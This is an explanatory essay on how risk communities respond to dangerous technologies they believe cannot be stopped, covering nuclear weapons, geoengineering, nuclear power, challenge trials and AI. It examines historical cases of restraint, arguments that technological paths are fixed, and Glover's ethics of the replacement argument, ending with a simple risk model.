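# How people respond to a dangerous technology they believe cannot be stopped

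## What does it mean to say that a dangerous technology cannot be stopped?

Scientists, activists and officials have several times faced a technology that they thought could kill people on a vast scale and that they expected someone to build no matter what they did. This happened with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and it has also happened with genetic engineering, biological weapons, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI). An *inevitability claim* is the belief that someone will build a technology, or that it will spread, no matter what a given person, group or state does. Such claims are common in *risk communities*, the researchers, activists, funders and officials who organise around the dangers of one technology. The claims affect what these people think is worth trying.

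People have broadly tried five responses to dangerous technologies. *Acceleration* means building the technology sooner or first in the belief that this makes the outcome better. Refugee physicists, for example, pressed the American government to look into an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. *Containment* means trying to keep knowledge, materials or equipment from reaching more people or states, as the United States did in 2022 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Regulation* puts binding rules on a technology through national law or treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, forbids its members to develop or stockpile germ weapons. *Advocacy* means trying to change decisions by persuading officials or mobilising the public, as the American campaign for a nuclear freeze did in the early 1980s. *Preparation* means getting ready because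 the technology may come anyway, as governments do when they store smallpox vaccine against a deliberate release. A *moratorium*, an agreed and temporary halt such as the one molecular biologists called in 1974 for some gene-splicing experiments, can achieve some of what regulation does without a law.

Whether a technology can be stopped depends on who is trying to stop it, but people easily go from thinking "I cannot stop this" to thinking "nobody can". A single physicist in 1939 could not prevent the atomic bomb. It does not follow that a government, or all governments together, could not.

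### Four claims in one word

People who call a technology inevitable also treat four claims about the technology itself as one, though a person can accept any one of them and doubt the others. The *discovery claim* is that the technology is physically possible, so someone will discover it. The *rivalry claim* is that rivals will build it because they benefit from doing so. The *spread claim* is that it will spread once it exists. The *catastrophe claim* is that catastrophe will follow.

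Technological determinism comes closest to asserting the whole set. In its strong form, as Jedlička defines it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also shapes technology, though technical momentum still matters most. Many historians of technology have abandoned the doctrine, and the American historian Thomas Hughes explained why in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) by comparing London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century with Chicago's. Chicago had a single system, a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, with high costs and low consumption. Hughes attributed the difference to Parliament, whose laws since 1882 had kept electricity supply inside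 old local boundaries so that local governments could go on regulating it, and not to any fault in British physics or engineers. The comparison is good evidence against the idea of one best technical path, but weaker evidence against the discovery claim, since Londoners did get electricity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of the discovery claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His *technological completion conjecture* is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". The conjecture doesn't specify which devices will provide these capabilities. If funders neglect one line of research, others may reach the same capability indirectly, or instruments and understanding may improve until the neglected route takes hardly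 any effort. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though they continue with science in general.

A ban on one field would still meet the conjecture's condition that efforts not cease, because research elsewhere would go on improving the tools. Only something like a general collapse of science would break it. The conjecture also sets no date. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), a shorter essay under the same title for a companion to the philosophy of technology, Bostrom asks people who doubt that certain technologies will ever come whether they mean not in fifty years, not in two hundred, or not in ten thousand. The difference matters greatly to someone deciding what to do about a weapon this decade. Bostrom also grants that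 research funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner, that the outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability does not mean using it.

The rivalry claim is about incentives. In the shorter essay, Bostrom observes that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others carried on and eventually gained enough of an advantage to invade it or force it to reform. He allows an exception for a world with a single highest authority, which would have no outside competitor. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed adoption. Because states mostly use technology invented abroad, this argument applies more to copying a weapon than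 to inventing one. If the pressure to adopt varies with the international system, as the argument implies, diplomacy may be able to lower it.

For an individual, the rivalry claim becomes the *replacement argument*, "if I don't build it, someone else will". Sam Altman put a version of it to Elon Musk in a 2015 email, months before they helped to found the AI company OpenAI. The more potential builders there are, the stronger the argument. If each has an even chance of success, independently of the rest, then when one of two builders withdraws, the chance that anybody succeeds falls from 75 to 50 per cent. When one of ten withdraws, it falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Real builders are not independent, and one laboratory's withdrawal may ease the pressure on its competitors or encourage them to take its place.

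Actors face a *collective action problem* when all would gain from holding back together but each fears to do so alone. Any agreement to hold back also needs *verification*, a way to check that the others are keeping it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas explains why many people expect both unilateral restraint and a joint ban to fail for AI. They think the advantages are too large for one actor to give up, and that states would struggle to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban on a fast-moving technology with civilian uses. Maas thinks this view is too pessimistic, and lists many technologies that states or firms delayed or dropped even though many people at the time thought them inevitable.

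How far the spread claim holds depends on what the technology is made from. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, might be expensive to develop and cheap to copy. But nuclear weapons require substantial infrastructure, which gives governments a *chokepoint*, a scarce input they can control to limit who builds the technology. People already disagreed about whether AI has one. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that progress in computing depends on a few costly chip factories, which nobody could develop in secret. Another writer, Berglas, had proposed outlawing more powerful processors, but told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed it would work.

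A technology can also become hard to dislodge once it is established. Hughes called this *technological momentum*, a concept he also set out in his 1983 history of electric power, which *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) discusses. A young system is fairly open to outside influence. As it grows, it gathers factories, trained staff, investors and regulators with a stake in its continuing, and it becomes harder to redirect. Consistent with this, Hughes's 1991 essay describes how the inventor Elmer Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Momentum is a weaker claim than determinism. The essay *Momentum* says that technology is not fate, yet people are clearly not free to make whatever they please. This is a problem for anyone who fears a technology, because it is easiest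 to steer while its danger is still hypothetical.

The catastrophe claim is that once a dangerous technology exists, harm will follow. Jedlička, borrowing from the historian Alex Roland, compares a technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. He objects that recent scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that checks it, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. The objection is fair, though it does not show that the opposition would succeed. And not every danger depends on a collective decision to use the technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe, because someone must also ensure that most of the others are safe or unable to do considerable harm. If they are right, a single careless builder might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

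### Which strategy follows from which claim

Each claim, taken alone, is a reason for some strategies and against others, and has no bearing on the rest.

| Claim | Supports | Counts against | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: someone will find it | Preparation | Hopes of permanent prohibition | Delay, containment, rules on use |
| Rivalry: others will build it because it pays | Acceleration; treaties with verification | Restraint by one party alone | Preparation |
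| Spread: it will not stay with its first builders | Preparation; a halt before the first success | Acceleration for the sake of a lasting lead; containment as more than delay | Rules on use |
| Catastrophe: disaster follows from its existence | Any attempt at prevention | Acceleration, preparation | Whether prevention can succeed |

People often make the rivalry and spread claims together, although the two are in tension. If rivals are close behind, that is a reason to build the technology first. But if whatever the winner builds soon leaks to everyone else, the winner gains only a short lead and has done the rivals' research for them.

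Somebody who fully believed all four claims would have no strategy left, so people who act must be weakening at least one of them, even if they don't admit it. Those who accelerate the technology assume that the outcome depends on who builds it, so they don't accept that catastrophe is bound to follow. Those who try to contain it think that its spread can be slow. Negotiators and campaigners think that what decision-makers want can change. When two members of a risk community both call a technology inevitable but recommend opposite policies, it is often because they have weakened different claims.

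### An earlier classification

For AI alone, Sotala and Yampolskiy had already sorted the proposals by where they would place the safeguard: in society, around the machine (by confining it or having other AIs police it), or inside the machine, in its goals and design. The societal options they listed were doing nothing, integrating AGIs into legal and economic life, regulating research, enhancing human abilities so that people could keep up, and relinquishing the technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000.

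They argued that doing nothing makes sense only if one is confident that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They saw no good grounds for confidence in any of these claims. They supported regulation because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios, but admitted that they did not know what form of regulation would be best. They rejected relinquishment as unviable because they knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general technology with so many uses.

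The five strategies are sorted by what worried people do, so they don't match the categories in Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier survey. They leave out doing nothing, which the survey includes. Acceleration has no heading in the survey, although the idea of building a safe AI first and using it to prevent others appears in a discussion of machines that only answer questions. Advocacy has no heading either, although the survey includes a remark that regulation may fail unless people working in the field accept the need for it. Limits on chip production, which Sotala and Yampolskiy file under relinquishment, count here as containment. Their research on confining machines and giving them acceptable values counts as preparation, and specifically as what Bostrom calls *differential development*, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy caution that it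 is often unclear which technologies are protective, since better communication networks might make an AGI more dangerous or might make the networks more resilient to attack. Sorting by action loses much of the engineering detail, but it also works for bombs and viruses, which have no goals to design.

### What would count as success

A strategy can succeed in at least five senses: the technology arrives later than it otherwise would, fewer people or states hold it, it takes a safer form, its holders do not use it, or refraining becomes a lasting norm among governments and scientists.

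A technology can be stopped in one of these senses and not in another. Nine states have nuclear weapons and none has exploded one in war since 1945, so the attempt to prevent the bomb failed, but the attempt to prevent its use has not failed yet. According to Maas in Verfassungsblog, the Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms in Japan for 250 years. The environmental writer Bill McKibben cited Japan's renunciation of guns as a precedent for stopping AGI research, and Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that Japan took part in the Second World War. The ban was an impressive delay but not a permanent renunciation, and the value of even a long delay depends on what people do with the time.

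Whether a treaty caused an outcome is harder to establish than the outcome itself. The treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Good compliance doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because states may have given up only what they did not want. A rule can even do harm while every member obeys it, if it prompts outsiders to develop the technology faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise this danger for limits on AGI research.

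Projects are usually abandoned for several reasons at once. The reasons Maas finds include cost, doubts about feasibility, institutional infighting, political instability, treaty commitments and public pressure. A government that cancels a weapon may have several of these reasons and announce only the one that sounds best.

Maas also thinks people underestimate how often restraint occurs, because new weapons and failed arms control are remembered while proposals that nobody built are mostly forgotten. Observers who do come across these proposals tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. Maas's inference seems right, but a historian looking for restraint can make the opposite mistake and treat a project that engineers dropped as hopeless as an example of prudence. Maas accepts that some of his cases ended because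 the people in charge thought the technology unworkable or too expensive.

Finally, much of the testimony comes from participants. Campaigners have donors to satisfy, laboratories in a race have reason to describe their own version as the safer one, and retired negotiators write the histories of their own treaties. Some scholars are participants too. Sotala belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is devoted to safe AGI, when he and Yampolskiy concluded that work on safe AGI deserved priority over plans for fitting AGIs into society. They may well have been right, but their judgement would be more persuasive coming from someone whose employer did not work on safe AGI.

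## How often have technologies that seemed inevitable been held back?

Nobody can give a rate, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people could have built but didn't. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who thinks people underestimate restraint, has started a list, and said in comments on an online forum that it had about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In some cases a state or firm decided alone, in some several parties agreed, and in others outsiders forced the decision. Maas scored the cases for how strong the restraint was and how well the lessons would carry over to AGI, but he called the scores subjective and said that many cases needed much more analysis. He also searched specifically for restraint, so his list can show that it happens in many fields, but not how often, because there is no total to compare the cases with.

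### The causes Maas found

In Verfassungsblog, Maas distinguishes delaying a technology from deliberately abandoning it. Many of the delays involved no decision to hold back. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was invented in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach based on explicit symbols. Maas also lists government policy, as in Japan's ban on firearms, and bureaucratic infighting, which slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet missile force. The last cause he lists is local taste. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and he attributes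 their decline to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, though poor batteries would explain the decline at least as well.

These delays count against the idea that a useful technology appears as soon as it is possible. They are weaker evidence about dangerous technologies, because hardly anyone involved was afraid of the shuttle or the sawmill itself.

The abandoned projects are more relevant. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, which Maas attributes to concern about risk and treaty commitments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Fear was less of a factor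 in some of the other cases. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, stopped a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear figures are the most useful in the survey because they come closest to providing a total from which to calculate a rate. Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 of them have left no current arsenal. But the count gives equal weight to a government that only studied the idea and to South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

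At a press conference in March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later, there are nine. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he meant this as a warning rather than a neutral forecast, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may have helped keep the number low. So may American security guarantees, which gave allies such as West Germany and Japan some of the protection they might otherwise have sought from their own bombs. The low number is evidence against the claim that a powerful weapon must spread quickly, but not evidence that anyone could have prevented its invention.

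### Three technologies with large benefits

The research group AI Impacts took a narrower approach in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looking for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching published work, then chose promising ones, so the three finished studies are not a random sample. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen other candidates it has not investigated, including airships, genetically modified crops and fracking.

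Jeffrey Heninger wrote the three studies. One, in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. He puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it, because its opponents stopped it at the research stage. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Heninger explains that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and that government funders tend to follow their advice. When somebody proposes an experiment,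 environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they can, persuade advisory committees and governments to refuse it. Large countries are then unwilling to use an untested method.

The benefit of geoengineering is disputed. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that over 40 experts warned it would almost certainly fail and would probably be dangerous. If they are right, governments have merely turned down a bad idea. Field tests would help settle the question, but opponents have prevented them.

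Only some countries resisted nuclear power. France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had no working plants by 1990. Germany chose to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. According to a paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, closing half the German plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion a year.

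In the United States, protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s and built national organisations from such local fights, but they never defeated nuclear power in national politics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction, and companies almost stopped building reactors. Heninger reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much.

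Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from all three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Korzekwa says nuclear costs rose tenfold and attributes the increase to safety oversight. Heninger is more cautious, calling the costs of nuclear power highly disputed. He does not know whether the regulators lacked a reason to keep plants affordable or whether activists set out to slow the industry. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) blames technological complexity as well as government policy. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because construction costs rose in most countries after 1970 but not in South Korea, where Heninger puts them at a quarter of the American level.

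Korzekwa also describes how restraint can reinforce itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building reactors by the same fraction, as is usual for a new technology. When construction slowed after 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely, and reactors stayed uncompetitive.

Still, the opposition that held back nuclear power when coal and gas were available may be too weak once a rich industry wants the electricity. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), AI companies hope to get five to fifty more gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028 and are pressing for faster construction, although large reactors produce at most about one gigawatt each and often take ten to twenty years to develop. AIER reports that American subsidies for nuclear power have grown under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

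The third study covers human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease to learn sooner whether the vaccine works. Researchers have used such trials for dozens of diseases, so AI Impacts (2023) describes them as slowed by ethical concerns but not fully resisted. The first challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines on conventional evidence. AI Impacts estimates that quicker challenge trials could have made vaccines available a few months earlier, saving trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives.

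Other estimates are lower. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that put the gain from challenge trials at one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each victim lost ten years, that would be 72,000 to 576,000 deaths prevented. In a 2021 *Cato Unbound* debate, Ben Bramble argued that challenge trials would have helped less than people suspected.

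The obstacle here was the institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve research on people. Korzekwa thinks such bodies can block very valuable things because they take the blame if they approve something that goes badly, get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them accountable for the benefits lost when they refuse.

Heninger's biggest doubt about all three cases is whether anybody was strongly tempted. Hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars were at stake, but he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier vaccine would have prevented many deaths without necessarily earning Pfizer much more money. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits people who never pay the utility for it. Heninger puts a large country's net gain from geoengineering at about $10 billion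 a year, and the whole world's at 100 to 1,000 times that. There were private gains too, since drug companies spend billions a year on trials. On the whole, the three studies are good evidence that societies will forgo large shared benefits, but they provide little evidence on the harder question of whether a company or an army will forgo a large benefit of its own.

### The case that the path is fixed

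Mechanize is an AI company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They claim this includes AI that can do every human job, so the only choice left is whether to speed it up or wait for others to build it.

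Barnett and colleagues conclude, partly from cases of simultaneous invention, that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022 and released it in 2023.

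Barnett and colleagues also see evidence in separate civilisations that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society eventually finds. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed independently of Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. They argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to contain printing, that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American controls on encryption collapsed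 within five years in the 1990s. They name one apparent exception, human cloning, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but not forgo it.

That rule also covers the other two AI Impacts cases, since neither geoengineering nor challenge trials would have given anyone a quick and overwhelming advantage over a rival. People outside the automation business have reached similar conclusions about bans. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts to ban technologies ranging from margarine to file sharing and finds none that was completely effective. He thinks bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved.

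### Replies to the determinists

Lists of simultaneous inventions, like Maas's list of restraint, don't show how common such cases are. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922 and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea. Measuring how often they do would require a survey of all ideas. From attempts at such a survey, Clancy tentatively puts the rate of simultaneous scientific discovery at 2–3 per cent, and the chance that somebody will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8 per cent.

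Those rates are much lower than the famous stories suggest. But researchers usually stop working on a problem once they see the answer in print, so the rates probably understate how many others would have found it if the first had not published. The rates are a reason to doubt that every invention has a second inventor a few months behind. They are a weaker reason for doubt when many well-funded groups are working on a famous problem, as they are in AI.

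Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes the argument from convergence in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. They could have used handcarts even without draught animals. The ancient Greeks built a complex astronomical calculator, and nobody made comparable machines again until at least the fourteenth century. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico did eventually adopt wheeled transport. Drago answers that if the theory allows for any delay, no evidence could refute it. This objection works against the claim that societies develop technologies in the same order. It is weaker against the claim that they all develop them eventually, which, like Bostrom's completion conjecture, sets no date.

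He finds the same circularity in the rule about decisive advantages. The rule's defenders can call an advantage decisive whenever people build the technology, and deny that it was whenever people abandon it. The rule can be tested only if somebody judges the advantage beforehand. Nuclear weapons come closest to such a test, because no government could doubt their power after 1945, and Barnett and colleagues chose the example themselves. The result is mixed, since most of the states with the greatest ambitions built them, but a larger number gave up their programmes or never got beyond considering one.

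Drago's example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors who feared climate change funded wind and solar power until both could compete with coal. This shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' proposed rule that a technology is easier to restrain when a substitute exists, although here people deliberately made the substitute.

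The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to a different assumption, that humanity will never be able to coordinate. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argues that its ability to act on purpose has been growing, and that a civilisation that could do so would be able to choose among technologies. The objection is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance if a dangerous technology arrives before humanity develops that ability.

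The essay by Barnett and colleagues ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. Drago says that people who really believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. This is a little unfair, since Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is fixed and say openly that they want it sooner. But a company that needs engineers benefits when engineers believe that refusing to join would change nothing.

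### Restraint or ordinary failure?

Maas's list probably misses forgotten cases of restraint and includes some projects that were merely useless, too expensive or redundant. For example, Maas says that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but Sandberg notes that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has a militarily useful way to change the weather even now. Sandberg also thinks that bans on human cloning succeeded because very few people wanted it. Writers on successful bans often mention an Ottoman ban on printing that supposedly lasted three centuries, but Sandberg finds little evidence that any comprehensive ban existed. Blinding lasers are a better example of restraint, because a 1995 protocol banned them when, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, their production and spread appeared imminent.

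The nuclear-powered aircraft, which is on Maas's list, shows how hard it is to establish why a technology was abandoned. From 1946 the American military tried to develop a bomber that a reactor could keep in the air for days. Maas attributes the abandonment of such aircraft to concerns about risk and cost. When Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, he explained to Congress that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. The need for one had also shrunk, because ballistic missiles could now reach the Soviet Union and tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in flight.

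Expense and the availability of cheaper alternatives seem to have been the main reasons why the United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, with safety adding to the expense. Fear of a crash did not stop the Air Force from flying a working reactor over the American south-west in a modified bomber between 1955 and 1957, though the reactor did not power the engines. But the crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, and the weight was one of the main reasons why a useful aircraft was so hard to build. A government that cared less about its airmen could have had a lighter one. The figures for weight and cost therefore partly reflect concern for safety, which a historian who reads only the official explanation will miss. The Soviet Union also flew a reactor in a bomber in the 1960s and built no operational nuclear aircraft, without any agreement to stop, which suggests that both governments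 had found cheaper ways to do the same job.

The United States cancelled a related weapon, its nuclear-powered cruise missile, in 1964, but in 2018 Russia announced that it was developing one.

A stricter list would include only technologies that worked, gave their owners a real advantage, and were given up by those owners at least partly because of the danger. It would have far fewer than 160 entries. Some of the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes and perhaps blinding lasers would stay on it, but the flying shuttle, the electric car and weather weapons would be removed.

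### How AI differs from the technologies people held back

Maas doubts that past restraint will transfer easily to AI. He names three features that seem to have helped when a state or firm held back on its own. The first is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, so cancelling meant giving up only a possible future benefit. The second is strong ownership of the technology by a single institution, which could decide alone to end the work. The third is public aversion to the technology. He judges all three to be absent or weaker in AI, which he says also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

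The nuclear-powered bomber earned nothing before it was finished, and one president could cancel it. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next, and several companies in more than one country are building models. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also thinks that a taboo on research, which delayed geoengineering, may come too late for AI because many people have already built careers in the field.

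Sandberg lists three conditions in which bans can work. The first is that the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or that its use is obvious. This gives slightly more hope for a ban on AI, because the most capable models need large data centres, at least for now. But Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. Sandberg's other conditions, that few people want the technology and that a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it, don't hold for AI.

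Korzekwa also argues that society can tolerate less failure in restraining some technologies than others. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants achieves about half of what they want. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

Public aversion can probably change faster than the other two features Maas names. He published his essay in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave most people their first direct experience of such a system. Nuclear power was already an established industry when many people turned against it, and public opposition still ended it in Germany and Italy.

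## How does belief in inevitability change the choice of strategy?

People must decide how to respond to a dangerous technology before they know whether it can be stopped, so they act on what they expect. Someone who believes it is coming anyway will see less reason to refuse to work on it and more reason to build it first. Physicists who feared a German bomb used a version of this replacement argument, "if I don't build it, someone else will", and so did the founders of several AI laboratories.

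### Glover on making no difference

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. A contract killer could offer the same defence, and most people would not accept it. Yet the argument is hard to answer for those who, like Glover, judge actions by their consequences. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an action that really makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover therefore has to look for differences that the scientist has overlooked.

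Some people claim only that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers them with a story about a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each bandit decides he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. His *principle of divisibility* would also apply to an engineer who is one of a thousand people speeding up a dangerous project. The principle doesn't settle the case of the weapons scientist, because his replacement would do the same harm.

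People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following his fellow philosopher David Lyons, thinks the answer depends on how one describes the action. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But this scientist is accepting a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position accepted, the results would be no worse than if they all refused. Leaving such details out of the description can lead to disastrous choices. A state that ignored how other states would react might decide to disarm, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

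Glover thinks the side effects of refusing offer a more promising reason to refuse. The scientist who refuses can look for the most useful research he can do. Refusing on principle may slightly change what other scientists think of weapons work, and it leaves him free to campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. He might instead take the job and work slowly to make the programme less productive, but he would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and people find it hard to confine that habit to one part of their lives. Choices can also form *spirals*, in which the number of people making a choice affects how many others make it, as when buyers desert a falling currency. If refusals can build on one another in this way, a single refusal may matter more than it seems to.

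The side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal would influence hardly anyone. He accepts that taking the job may then have better consequences overall.

Someone who believes a dangerous technology cannot be stopped could still refuse to take part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended something close to it with the story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners and is told they will free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams doubted that accepting was obviously right. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer if the traveller refuses in order to keep his conscience clear, though Glover would admire a man who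 could not bring himself to shoot.

Fairness might be another reason to refuse. Glover gives it little weight when someone's failure to do his part doesn't make anyone else's part harder. The Pomona College notes reply that someone who cares about fairness thinks shirking is wrong even if it burdens no one. This objection matters when scientists have agreed to hold back together, since anyone who breaks the agreement exploits the others' restraint.

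### The argument in numbers

The replacement argument includes one probability, that somebody else will build the technology, but several others also matter. For example, a laboratory might fear a technology and believe it would build that technology more carefully than anyone else.

If the laboratory abstains, others build the technology with probability 0.9, and their version carries a 0.30 risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. If the laboratory enters, someone will certainly build it. The laboratory finishes first with probability 0.4, and its version carries a 0.10 risk. Otherwise its rivals finish first, and their risk rises to 0.35 because they have to hurry. The total risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.25, slightly lower than if the laboratory abstains.

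| Change to the figures | Risk if it abstains | Risk if it enters | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.25 | Enter |
| Others build with probability 0.8, not 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Abstain |
| Hurried rivals' risk is 0.40, not 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.28 | Abstain |
| The laboratory's own risk is 0.20, not 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | Abstain |
| Its safety research cuts hurried rivals' risk to 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | Enter |

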